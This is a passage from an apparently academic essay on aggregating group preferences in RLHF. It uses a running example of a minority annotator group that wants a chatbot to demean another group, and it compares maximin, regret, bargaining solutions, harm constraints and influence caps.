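Rawls argued against utilitarianism that some satisfactions shouldn't count like others, which Cohen calls the offensive tastes criticism. The pleasure a person takes in discriminating against others, or in giving them less liberty, deserves condemnation from the point of view of justice, and the preference behind it has no claim to satisfaction. Sen pointed out that this criticism applies to any view on which a just distribution depends only on how much welfare each person has. A worst-group objective depends only on group rewards, so it is open to the same criticism.

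Cohen treats this as separate from the expensive tastes criticism, which he answers by asking what people are responsible for. For offensive tastes, he suggests that an egalitarian could move to something like "equality of inoffensive welfare". Responsibility seems irrelevant to these tastes. A man whose parents taught him to despise T did not choose his contempt, but that is no reason for anyone to indulge it.

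If the chatbot can recognise H's members and give B only to them, H's taste would no longer be expensive, but it would still be offensive, because the chatbot would be writing material that demeans T for the people most eager to have it.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion from within utilitarianism. His theorem is a standard argument for adding up people's preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how AI researchers use it. If everyone's preferences and the system's satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. But in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), Harsanyi excluded clearly antisocial preferences from the sum, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other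 people, which gives no one a reason to help satisfy ill will. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count towards the social good.

Dworkin instead separated personal preferences from external ones, which concern what other people receive, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). The political preferences in his 1981 essay are external in this sense. Suppose a medicine is scarce, and many healthy citizens want a white patient to have it although a Black patient needs it more. If a government counts their preference, the Black patient's chances depend on what strangers think of him as well as on how many people need the medicine. Dworkin also objected to counting well-meaning external preferences. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer's wish in effect counts more than once.

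The political theorist Robert Goodin's essay "Laundering Preferences" (1986) compares two ways of acting on such arguments. A government can filter the inputs by ignoring nasty preferences when it adds up what people want, or filter the outputs by counting every preference and then refusing to act on a result that violates someone's rights. Goodin defended filtering the inputs, partly because the reason to respect preferences is respect for people, which can't justify honouring a wish to humiliate some of them. AI developers can similarly filter inputs by changing the data or scores used in training, or filter outputs by restricting what the trained model may do.

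### Correcting the scores

If the developers accept one of these arguments and decide to launder H's scores, the obvious step is to remove H's pleasure in B. In the table, we assume that the reference model gives A and B equally often, and that H's members would rate both answers as M does if they had no feelings about T.

| Correction to H's scores | H's score for A | H's score for B | What the maximin chatbot gives | M's reward |
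|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | Always B | 0.20 |
| Remove pleasure at seeing T demeaned | 0.10 | 0.10 | A and B equally often | 0.55 |
| Also remove displeasure at seeing T respected | 0.90 | 0.20 | Always A | 0.90 |

The obvious step stops H from pulling the chatbot towards B, but H's low score still prevents the chatbot from learning that M prefers A. In the middle row, H's reward stays at 0.10 whatever the chatbot does and is always the lowest, so no change of policy can raise the minimum. Only the penalty for leaving the reference model still affects training, and it keeps the chatbot where it started.

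The last correction works, but it needs an estimate of how H's members would rate A if they didn't mind its respect for T. A developer can't get that estimate from the members' choices, and one who guesses it is to some extent inventing H's preferences.

### Who draws the line?

Gabriel asks whether a system should learn from everyone or leave out people who are clearly unethical or unreasonable, and gives sociopaths and fundamentalists as examples. Few people would defend learning values from sociopaths. Fundamentalists are a harder case, because people who disagree with a religion might apply that label to many of its ordinary believers.

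Even if a system followed only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes, some of those preferences could still be harmful. Gabriel points out, following the philosopher David Hume, that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. H's members might know everything about T and still want to see T demeaned. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out bad goals, but they disagree about which goals those are. A filter that excludes H's preference therefore contains a moral judgement, and the developers can't get that judgement from data about what people already believe.

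Letting a majority of annotators judge what is harmful creates a different risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgements of harm will almost certainly cause harm. The majority may also mistake unfamiliar views for dangerous ones. A filter built on the majority's judgements could then let through the majority's contempt for T and remove T's angry complaints as hostile.

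Maximin makes these errors more serious. Under average training, wrongly excluding a group with 5 per cent of users removes 5 per cent of the influence. Under maximin, the decision to admit or exclude a group can shift almost all the weight. In the running example, H controls the chatbot if the developers judge its preference merely unpopular, and has no influence if they judge it harmful. Every group would therefore have a strong reason to dispute where the line falls, and a group could remove a rival by persuading the developers that the rival is extreme.

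Filtering also destroys information. H's members have opinions about spelling, medical advice and how long an answer should be, and most of these have nothing to do with T. Even their hostility is worth recording, since developers can't check a filter without examples of what it should catch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating collected preferences as evidence about what matters, not as the final objects of concern. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, similarly separates learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. Developers who follow this approach would keep a record of H's choices and limit only the effect of those choices on the chatbot.

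### Removing data or groups

The simplest intervention happens before anyone fits a reward model. Developers could remove H's annotators, or remove only the comparisons that involve demeaning answers.

Removing the annotators works if it is nearly complete. Suppose a screening test catches 90 per cent of them. Under average training, the rest would make no difference. Under maximin, if the clustering step still puts the rest, now 0.5 per cent of annotators, in a separate group, they select B just as the full 5 per cent did. If the developers have allowed too few groups to separate them, they are merged into M and lose most of their influence. The outcome then depends on the number of groups, a technical setting unrelated to whether H's preference is harmful.

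Removing the comparisons that involve demeaning answers keeps H's members in the data and preserves their views on everything else. But it also deletes the choices in which M and T rejected those answers. The reward models would then have learned nothing directly about such answers and might score them highly. It would be safer to delete only H's choices in those comparisons, although the developers would again have to decide whose choices count.

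### A constraint that no reward can override

Developers can instead leave the group rewards alone and restrict what the chatbot may do. They train a separate score c(x, y) for how harmful an answer y is to prompt x, and then look for the policy that maximises

min over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ ε

where ε is the largest average harm they will accept. This resembles Mill's harm principle, which Gabriel gives as an example of a nested rule, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

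A constraint of this kind has the same effect however much H wants B, whereas a penalty subtracted from the score of each demeaning answer allows more harm the more strongly a group wants it. A penalty of 0.5 outweighs H's gain of 0.1, so the chatbot always gives A. But if H hated T more and scored B at 0.90, the maximin chatbot would give B 53 per cent of the time. Only a penalty above 0.8 would prevent this, so the developers would have to know in advance how intense the worst preference would be.

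With a worst-group objective, a chatbot can use up any average limit above zero to benefit the worst-off group, so the limit should apply to each answer separately. Suppose c is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the developers set ε to 0.1 as a margin for error. The chatbot would then give B 10 per cent of the time, because H holds all the weight and every extra use of B raises H's reward slightly. M would get 0.83 and H 0.11. Under average training, the chatbot would not use this margin.

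H also still influences the choice among the answers the constraint permits. Suppose answer C insinuates what B says openly, and the harm score misses it. If H scores C at 0.12 and M scores it at 0.50, the maximin chatbot always gives C. Compared with A, this lowers the score of each member of M by 0.4 and raises the score of each member of H by 0.02. Gabriel notes that constrained training methods require developers to specify the constraint fully in advance and tend to respect it only approximately. Those weaknesses are worse when the group with the most weight benefits from every gap in the constraint. A constraint therefore works better alongside a correction to H's scores than in place of one.

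The closest case in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments is a simulated group of annotators who wanted the model to be unfriendly to them, not to anyone else.

### Scoring only one's own treatment

Dworkin's distinction supports the earlier suggestion to ask annotators which answer they would rather receive themselves and to train only on those replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these self-regarding preferences "welfare preferences" and think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to them.

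Gabriel mentions two sorts of preference that this question might exclude. Some are about how other people behave, such as disapproval of their sexuality, and others are malicious, such as a wish to see someone fail painfully. The question should help with disapproval, as in the earlier contraception example, but it works badly on malice, because H's members may sincerely enjoy reading B and would choose it for themselves. Dworkin saw this difficulty in the case of a white student who prefers a segregated classroom for his own education, but only because of his view of Black people. Dworkin called such preferences parasitic on external ones and thought they should be excluded too, which again requires judging why people want what they want.

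Asking people only about themselves can also remove T's protection. Suppose M's members scored B at 0.20 only because they disliked seeing T demeaned, and would otherwise find it as useful as A. Under this question, they would score both at 0.90. If T gives no ratings, nothing in the data then counts against B, while H's members still say they prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example. Most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, which is good evidence about their enjoyment but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should write them.

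One answer is to ask the people who bear the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it, and would consider giving copyright holders a veto. They also mention putting all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. That is a maximin rule applied to judgements of harm, and H could exploit it by objecting fiercely to A. Annotators would have to be asked whether an answer harms them personally, and someone would still have to check their replies.

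Another possibility is to replace preferences with interests. Gabriel describes a system that promotes what is objectively good for people, such as health, education, security and a sense of self-worth. H's low score would then matter little, since its members don't need to see T demeaned to live well. B would also damage T's interest in self-worth. People disagree less about the basic elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want. But Gabriel doesn't think interests are enough either. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and a society may benefit from punishing an innocent scapegoat, so the system would still need principles of justice to settle conflicts between people.

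### Deciding the boundary in public

Each of these methods requires someone to judge what counts as harm, and Gabriel asks who has the right to make such decisions. He argues that the central task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different reasonable beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

More specifically, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate the norms for that kind of system, and that developers should train the system to follow them. A chatbot could then serve each user's own aims within limits that protect others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. People can also debate a standard for demeaning content without understanding how training works.

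They also say that developers should be able to justify the norms to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Unlike a reward, the result of this test depends on the reason for an objection. T's members can object to B because it demeans them, but H's members can object to A only because it doesn't demean T, which is hard to present as a reasonable complaint. The test gives the opposite result in the version of the example where A mocks H, as it should.

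The difficulty is in the word "reasonably". If any group could veto a norm for any reason, H could block every rule that protected T. If a majority vote decided, T would have five votes in 100 and would win only if most other people already sympathised. A process that avoids both problems has to weigh the reasons people give, and its organisers have to decide whose reasons count. They still have that power when the deliberation is public, but other people can see how they use it and challenge their decisions.

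When people don't reach agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically accept, or letting each side run its own system. Separate systems suit disputes that hardly affect outsiders, such as those over tone or length, but they don't suit H, whose own chatbot would produce more of the material that harms T. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms other people, and they hope the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

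Whichever method developers choose, Wu and Bodhwani ask them to report what they constrain, who defined the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations disproportionately. They list a dataset that could help, Demo-SafetyBench, which covers 14 safety domains and keeps demographic details so that researchers can test whether communities differ in what they consider unsafe. They add that for high-stakes uses, developers may need to justify the boundary through public participation or institutions, as well as by how well it predicts people's judgements.

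Disproportionate suppression of H's preferences doesn't by itself show that a constraint is unfair. A ban on B removes only H's favourite answer, as it should, but a ban on H's dialect would produce the same disproportion. Developers could tell the two apart by measuring how often the constraint blocks H's preferred answers on prompts unrelated to T. If it blocks them much more often than M's on questions about cooking or tax, it is penalising H's members for something other than their wish to see T demeaned.

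## Does measuring each group against its own best outcome solve the problem?

In the running example, H's reward never rises above 0.2 because no available answer suits H better. A maximin objective treats this low reward the same way as one caused by neglect. Developers can instead measure how far each group falls short of its own best outcome. The three common ways of doing this produce three different chatbots in the running example.

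### Three ways to keep score

A group's regret is the best reward it could have had minus the reward it gets. M's best reward is 0.9, under A, and H's is 0.2, under B. If the chatbot gives A with probability p, M's regret is 0.7(1 − p) and H's is 0.1p. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.875.

A group's relative satisfaction is its reward divided by the highest reward it could get. For M this is (0.2 + 0.7p)/0.9, and for H it is (0.2 − 0.1p)/0.2. The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.61, where each group gets about 70 per cent of its highest possible reward.

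Under 0-to-1 scaling, a group's worst answer counts as 0, its best as 1, and the rest fall in between. M's scaled reward is then p and H's is 1 − p, so maximin gives each answer half the time.

| Objective | Share of A | M's reward | H's reward | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Plain maximin | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest largest regret | 87.5% | 0.8125 | 0.1125 | 0.78 |
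| Highest lowest relative satisfaction | 61% | 0.626 | 0.139 | 0.60 |
| Maximin after 0-to-1 scaling | 50% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

All three are much better for M than plain maximin, and regret comes closest to the average-reward chatbot. To see why, suppose no response could please H, which rated both answers at 0.1. Its regret would be zero and its relative satisfaction 100 per cent under every policy, so it would never be the worst-off group, and the chatbot would always give A. H's influence shrinks smoothly as its preference weakens. If H preferred B by 0.01, a chatbot minimising the largest regret would give A 98.6 per cent of the time.

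Even if H rates A at 0.2000 and B at 0.2001, the 0-to-1 scaling stretches that difference to the full range, and the chatbot still gives B half the time. If H is exactly indifferent, the scaling divides zero by zero, so the developers need a convention. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an indifferent person a score of 0 for everything. That is harmless in its theory, which adds up the scores, but under a maximin rule it would leave the indifferent group permanently at the bottom. A score of 1 would avoid this.

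### H's weight has not changed

The improvement is smaller than the table suggests. Compared with always answering A, the regret chatbot lowers each M member's reward by 0.0875 and raises each H member's by 0.0125. Plain maximin trades M's reward for H's at the same rate, but continues until the chatbot never answers A.

H's group weight also stays at 0.875 under all three measures, because A and B tie only at that weight. The size of H doesn't matter either. If H were one user in a million, under regret everyone would still get B 12.5 per cent of the time. And if B demeans a third group, as in the last section, then 12.5, 39 or 50 per cent of the chatbot's answers would demean that group, depending on the measure.

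Economists have a way to take group size into account again. In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026) study a planner who must apply one rule to people who respond to it differently. Their example is a German mentoring programme that helped disadvantaged adolescents and set back better-off ones. If the planner can't use family background to decide who gets a mentor, mentoring everyone gives the highest average outcome, but the better-off group has a regret of 0.22 while the disadvantaged group has none.

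Kitagawa and colleagues consider a planner who raises each group's regret to a power and minimises the population average of the result. With a power of 1, this is the same as maximising average welfare. The best rule gives mentoring to 88 per cent of adolescents when the power is 2 and to 82 per cent when it is 3. Their rounded figures imply that minimising the largest regret, which is the limit as the power grows, would mean mentoring about 75 per cent.

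In the running example, a power of 2 gives A 99.9 per cent of the time, a power of 3 gives it 98.8 per cent, and a power of 10 gives it 92 per cent. H then has some influence, but a small group has less than a large one with the same complaint. The power has no natural value, so the developers have to decide how heavily to penalise unequal regret.

### Constants, scales and new answers

The measures also respond differently when H's scores or the available answers change. The table gives the share of A.

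| Change | Plain maximin | Regret | Relative satisfaction | 0-to-1 scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.5% | 61% | 50% |
| Add 0.5 to both of H's rewards | 62.5% | 87.5% | 84% | 50% |
| Multiply H's rewards by ten | 100% | 41% | 61% | 50% |
| Add an answer C that M rates 0 and H rates 0.22 | 0% | 85% | 56% | 38% |

Pairwise choices can't fix the level of a group's rewards, so a good measure should not change when a constant is added to all of them. Regret and the 0-to-1 scaling meet this requirement because both use differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Relative satisfaction is a ratio, and adding 0.5 to rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 moves their ratio from 0.5 to about 0.86. It therefore makes sense only if a reward of zero means something, such as an answer with no value at all, and a reward model fitted to comparisons has no such zero.

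Regret fails the next test, which multiplies H's rewards by ten. H's gap rises from 0.1 to 1, and the share of A falls from 87.5 to 41 per cent. With two opposed groups, regret gives each answer a share proportional to the gap of the group that prefers it, so B's share is 0.1/(0.7 + 0.1) before the change and 1/(0.7 + 1) after. This is the intended result if the gaps reflect how much each group cares. But fitted gaps also reflect how consistently annotators choose, and careless labelling that halved H's original gap would raise the share of A to 93 per cent. Relative satisfaction and the 0-to-1 scaling are unaffected by the multiplication because it cancels in the division.

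In the last row, the chatbot does not give C under any of the four objectives, because C would harm M too much for the little it adds for H. But adding C as an option still raises H's best outcome from 0.2 to 0.22, which increases H's regret under every other answer and therefore B's share. The effect is larger under the 0-to-1 scaling, because C also becomes M's worst answer, which raises M's scaled score under B.

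This makes the list of possible answers open to dispute. A language model can write an enormous number of answers to any prompt, including terrible ones, and the developers have to decide which ones count. If they include a page of gibberish that both groups rate at 0, the 0-to-1 scaling becomes the same as relative satisfaction, and the share of A rises from 50 to 61 per cent. Peitler and Schlag object to an earlier proposal that left the reference set open, because a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the set. They propose two fixed choices, the options currently available or all the options possible in the setting. For a chatbot, the limit on how far training may move it from the reference model could determine which answers count, since it rules out those the reference model almost never gives.

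### Groups as bargainers

Each of these measures matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a theory of fair bargaining that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. In a bargaining problem, several parties can each gain by agreeing, and each has a fallback if they don't. The solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its fallback. Relative satisfaction uses a reward of zero as the fallback, and maximin after 0-to-1 scaling uses each group's worst answer.

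Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply this idea to prediction models that serve several groups. For each group, they measure what share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline the model achieves, then maximise the lowest share. They also show that minimising the largest regret corresponds to another bargaining solution, the equal-loss solution, in which all parties end up equally far below their best.

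In their main example, Han and colleagues predict income from age in North Dakota. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret captured 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but it made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74 per cent of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues' measure captured 57 per cent of the possible improvement for each group. Across the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature they examined, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other in 26 per cent of cases.

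Han and colleagues present the regret result as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what the errors mean. Compared with the 57 per cent solution, the regret model gave each non-white worker an extra 25 per cent of a large possible improvement, while each white worker lost 131 per cent of one a tenth as large. If the white workers' possible improvement counts as 1 unit, each non-white worker gained 2.5 units and each white worker lost 1.3. Someone who thinks an equal error matters equally in both groups could reasonably prefer the regret model, if the groups were the same size. Han and colleagues don't claim their measure is always better. They recommend choosing between the solutions by the properties that matter in a given case.

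For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one with four properties. It wastes nothing, it treats the parties alike, it is unaffected by changes of scale, and it never leaves a party worse off when new options raise that party's best outcome and leave the other's best unchanged. In the example with answer C, the last property protects H, whose reward rises, but M's reward falls from 0.626 to 0.590. With three or more parties, the solution can be wasteful. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a case in which it leaves three people with half a unit each, although another outcome would be better for some and worse for none. Han and colleagues address this by raising the lowest share as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

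Han and colleagues also prove that their solution never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, as long as the baseline is among the models the developers could choose. Using regret does not guarantee this. With a reference model that gives A and B equally often, H starts at 0.15, and the regret chatbot lowers it to 0.1125.

In the running example, though, the guarantee prevents any improvement. If the reference model is the fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the reference model itself, because each group can block any change, as it could when the developers set each group's average reward under the reference model to zero. M stays at 0.55 when it could rise to 0.90. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) criticizes the solution in general for this problem, because one party that can't gain without others losing keeps everybody at the default.

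A different fallback doesn't help much. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) considers groups of patients who can learn from one another's treatment, and uses what each group would achieve alone as the fallback. Sharing information lets every group do better than that, so there are gains to divide. Here, M alone would get 0.9 and H alone 0.2, and no shared chatbot gives both groups that much. Opposed groups have no gains from sharing a policy to bargain over, unless training one model instead of two saves money or data.

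Baek and Farias use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback. With a fallback of zero, it gives A 86 per cent of the time in the running example, for rewards of 0.80 and 0.114. Like relative satisfaction, it isn't affected by a change in H's scale. Answer C doesn't affect it either, because by definition removing unchosen options doesn't change its outcome. It is an attractive compromise, but its result still depends on the fallback. If each group's fallback is its own worst answer, it gives A half the time.

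Economists often add up the scaled scores instead of maximising the lowest, a method known as relative utilitarianism. If each user in the running example contributes a score of at most 1, A scores 95 and B scores 5, so A wins. If each group counts equally instead, A and B tie, and the rule ranks all policies equally.

Peitler and Schlag derive relative utilitarianism from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences, so there is a principled reason to use it beyond convenience. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three earlier derivations and notes that each justifies the scaling differently. The scaling is less well justified in computer science. Aziz (2019) observes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that papers often defend their scaling by citing earlier papers that did the same.

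### Regret in training

Measuring each group against its own best outcome solves the problem of losses that can't fall. Mo and colleagues first train the best model for each group separately and record its loss. They then train one shared model to minimise the largest gap between a group's loss under the shared model and its recorded loss. In the earlier example with true slopes of 0 and 1, the shared model has a slope of 0.5 however noisy either group's data are.

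The same correction works for the erratic group that chooses X over Y 60 per cent of the time and the steady group that chooses Y 95 per cent of the time. Minimising the larger loss gave X a share of 50 per cent. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss first reduces the best share for X to about 30 per cent, where both groups are 0.197 above their minimum. The other group's inconsistency no longer forces the steady group to give up its preference.

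Minimising the largest regret helps less with extreme groups. Mo and colleagues prove that in linear regression, when the groups' inputs vary in the same way, the minimax-regret model lies at the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the groups' own best models. Only the groups on its edge affect the result. If three groups want answers of 100, 150 and 2,000 words and dislike each extra or missing word equally, an answer of 1,050 words minimises the largest regret but suits none of them. Adding a tiny group that wanted 4,000 words would move the length to 2,050. Using regret stops a group from gaining influence by being hard to please, but it can still gain influence by wanting something far from what others want.

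Nobody can observe a group's best outcome, and errors in estimating it matter most for small groups. A model trained on a hundred choices can memorise them, which makes the group's lowest achievable loss look close to zero. The group's regret then looks almost as large as its loss, and the problem that regret was meant to solve returns. In Han and colleagues' guarantee for a relative measure, the estimation error is inversely proportional to the smallest improvement possible for any group, so one group with little to gain makes the result less certain for every group.

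Computing the benchmark may be cheaper for language models than it sounds. When training includes the penalty for leaving the reference model, the best score that group u could reach on a prompt, net of the penalty, is

β · ln E₀[exp(rᵤ/β)]

where E₀ is an average over the reference model's answers. Developers could estimate this by sampling answers and scoring them, without training a separate model for each group. The estimate will be too low if the group's favourite answers are so rare that the sample misses them.

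*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) already uses regret in preference training, but to deal with the risk that the learned reward is wrong. Standard robust methods judge a policy by its reward under the least favourable plausible reward model, while this paper compares the policy with the best policy for that same reward model. If developers treated the groups' rewards as the set of plausible reward models, the calculation would be the same as in the running example. They would first have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, because these rewards don't already share one, as plausible corrections to a single reward model do.

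### Each group against its own best mix

Brodkey and colleagues' coffee study is the closest existing test of group-specific benchmarks in preference training. Their distortion ratio, a group's best achievable welfare divided by the welfare it gets, is the inverse of relative satisfaction. The worst-served group's average ratio was 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under a group-blind baseline, so it got about 93 and 78 per cent of its best achievable welfare, respectively.

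Their method keeps a separate mix for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all the user's groups. It shows the user two responses, records which one they choose, and adjusts the mix and influence of each of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training. The groups may overlap. This matters because one person can be over 45, a coffee novice and a parent, but receives only one cup of coffee.

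To measure how much the group information contributed, Brodkey and colleagues also ran their algorithm with everyone in a single group, which gave a ratio of 1.25. Almost all the improvement therefore came from letting the policy see who was asking. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The ratio was 1.07 for the group-aware method, 1.36 for the baseline and 1.35 for the single-group version.

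Letting the policy depend on who is asking would also remove the conflict in the running example, and both ratios would be exactly 1. The coffee study doesn't show how well any measure divides a shared policy between opposed groups, because none of its baselines is a single mix chosen to minimize the worst ratio. This reading is consistent with Brodkey and colleagues' proof that no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a group-blind policy when user information reveals nothing about preferences.

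The ratio also depends on where the zero point is set. Brodkey and colleagues set the lowest rating to zero and treat equal steps in rating as equal steps in welfare for everyone, and they list both choices as limitations. They chose their groups partly because those groups disagreed with the majority, and they had explored the coffee data before settling on the groups. The comparison between methods is still informative, but the size of the gain may differ for other groups.

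### What the scaling hides

Because 0-to-1 scaling ignores the size of a group's gains and losses, it can reverse a decision. Peitler and Schlag describe a shop that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The separate prices give students a consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults $61,250. The single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, which is $11,250 more in total. But it lowers the students' surplus from 25 to 6 per cent of the most they could have had, and raises the adults' only from 25 to 33 per cent. If the groups are equally large, the scaled scores therefore add up to more under separate prices.

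Peitler and Schlag regard this as an advantage because nobody will make the adults compensate the students, and the lower weight on the adults' surplus allows for the missing payment. That may be reasonable for the shop. In the running example, the same scaling treats H's 0.1 as equal to M's 0.7, and the scores give us no reason to think H's 0.1 is worth more than 0.1.

How much damage the scaling does depends on which answers the developers include. Peitler and Schlag describe five children and two options, an example they take from another economist. Under the first option, four children each get 1,001 toys and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four each get 1,000 toys and the fifth lives. If each child's scores are scaled over these two options alone, losing one toy counts as much as dying, so the first option wins four to one when the scores are added. A maximin rule would rank the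 two options equally. If the scale also includes outcomes where each of the other children dies, losing a toy counts for almost nothing and the second option wins. Scaling over every possible outcome is therefore safer than scaling over the available ones. For a chatbot, this would mean including answers that seriously harm each group, even if the chatbot would never give them.

### Groups that every model serves badly

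H's maximum of 0.2 may have nothing to do with its tastes. In the version where H's members speak a rare language, the chatbot writes that language badly whichever answer it gives. Always giving B leaves H with zero regret and 100 per cent relative satisfaction, so by either measure H would appear perfectly served despite receiving garbled answers. Under plain maximin, H at least counts as badly off, although the resulting policy ruins the answers for M.

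H's regret also rises when the developers start to fix the problem. Suppose new training data make possible an answer in H's language that H would rate at 0.9. Until the chatbot gives that answer, H's regret under A is 0.8 instead of 0.1, though H's experience hasn't changed. A company that published its largest regret would look better if it never found out what it could do for H.

A group's "best outcome" could mean the best answers this model can already write, the best it could write with more data, or the answers other groups receive. The choice determines whether H's low score reflects its tastes or gives it a fair complaint. Dworkin raised the same question about Jack and Jill, whose regret meant nothing until someone had settled their fair shares. To find out whether H is badly served, developers need a benchmark that doesn't depend on H's own best outcome, such as a reading test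 or the quality of the answers M gets.

### Overstating what one could have had

A group gains under plain maximin by reporting low scores, and under regret by exaggerating the difference between its favourite answer and the alternative. If H rates A honestly at 0.1 but claims that B is worth 1, the chatbot gives A 44 per cent of the time instead of 87.5 per cent, and H's true reward rises from 0.1125 to 0.156. M can reply by rating A at 1 and B at 0. Once both groups rate their favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0, the chatbot gives each answer half the time.

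Exaggeration has the same result under relative satisfaction. H's best lie is to rate A at 0, which also lowers A's share to 44 per cent, and M's best reply is to rate B at 0. The 0-to-1 scaling converts every group's ratings into the extreme ones it would be tempted to give, so with two answers no group can gain by exaggerating.

With three answers, a group can gain by misreporting its ratings. Suppose a compromise, D, is worth 0.70 to M and 0.16 to H. If both groups rate honestly, maximin over the scaled scores gives D about 90 per cent of the time and B the rest, and H's reward is 0.164. If H claims that D is worth only 0.13, D's share drops to 71 per cent, B takes the rest, and H's true reward rises to 0.172, while M's falls from 0.65 to 0.55. If H rates D at 0.12, maximin no longer gives D at all and splits its answers between A and B, which leaves H with 0.15. To gain from this lie,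 a group therefore needs a fairly good idea of how the others have rated the answers.

Regret is easier to manipulate through pairwise choices than plain maximin was. Those choices determine the gap between a group's rewards but not their level, and a group can easily widen the gap by agreeing to choose more consistently. In the running example, H's honest members would pick B 52.5 per cent of the time. If they agreed to pick it 90 per cent of the time, their fitted gap would rise from 0.1 to 2.2, and the regret chatbot would give A only 24 per cent of the time.

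## Do caps on a group's influence work?

In the running example, H makes up only 5 per cent of users but has at least 87.5 per cent of the weight under both plain maximin and regret. Developers can cap a group's influence by limiting its weight according to its size, mixing the worst-group objective with an ordinary average, or no longer counting a group's satisfaction once it has enough. Each method can make the chatbot answer A, but each depends on a number that the developers have to choose.

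### Averaging over the worst-off people

Suppose the developers score the chatbot by the average reward of its worst-off 10 per cent of users, and assign each user their group's average reward. If the chatbot always answers A, half of the worst-off tenth comes from H and half from M, so the average is 0.5. If it always answers B, everyone gets 0.2. Always answering A therefore scores higher than always answering B or any mix of the two.

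For any fraction α, a group's weight can't exceed its share of users divided by α. An α of 1 gives the ordinary average, and a very small α gives plain maximin. H makes up 5% of users, so its weight can't exceed 0.05/α. A and B tie when H's weight is 0.875, so H regains control only when α is below about 0.057.

Risk analysts call this kind of average the conditional value at risk. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same equivalence for an AI system's trajectories, the sequences of actions it takes. Averaging over the worst fraction α of trajectories multiplies their weight by as much as 1/α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that improves the worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt. That is a different goal from protecting people, since a model could avoid its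 worst responses to every prompt and still ignore a minority's wishes.

The cap in effect limits the majority's loss relative to H's gain. If H's weight can't exceed w, the chatbot moves towards H only when each member of M loses less than w/(1 − w) for every unit that a member of H gains. With α at 0.1, that limit is 1. In the original example each member of M loses 7 per unit, so H gets nothing, though plain maximin would make the trade. In the version where H rated B at 0.9, each member of M loses 0.88 per unit, and H gets everything that plain maximin would give it.

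The cap also makes the arbitrary level of H's scores irrelevant. With α at 0.1, the chatbot always answers A, whatever constant the developers add to those scores.

It also does well on the hostile examples. When α is 0.1, T keeps all the protection maximin gave it against the 95 per cent of users who enjoyed seeing it demeaned, and the 5 per cent of users in H can't impose their preference for mildly demeaning answers.

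T keeps its protection because it has 5 per cent of the users. If it had 1 per cent, its weight would be capped at 0.1, below the 0.18 needed to outweigh the majority's enjoyment, and the chatbot would demean T in every answer. T's members would have the same complaint as before, even though maximin was meant to protect groups of this size.

The cap also depends only on numbers. In the version where A is full of jokes at H's expense, H's scores are the same as in the original example, so the chatbot keeps telling the jokes. The urgency of a complaint, which Scanlon thought decisive, has no effect on the cap.

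The cap does not limit groups whose share of users is larger than α. For example, the erratic group that chose X over Y 60 per cent of the time forced a steady group to accept an even split. If each group has half the users, a cap with α at 0.1 would not change this. The developers would have to raise α above 0.61 to reduce the erratic group's influence, and they would then be close to training on the average.

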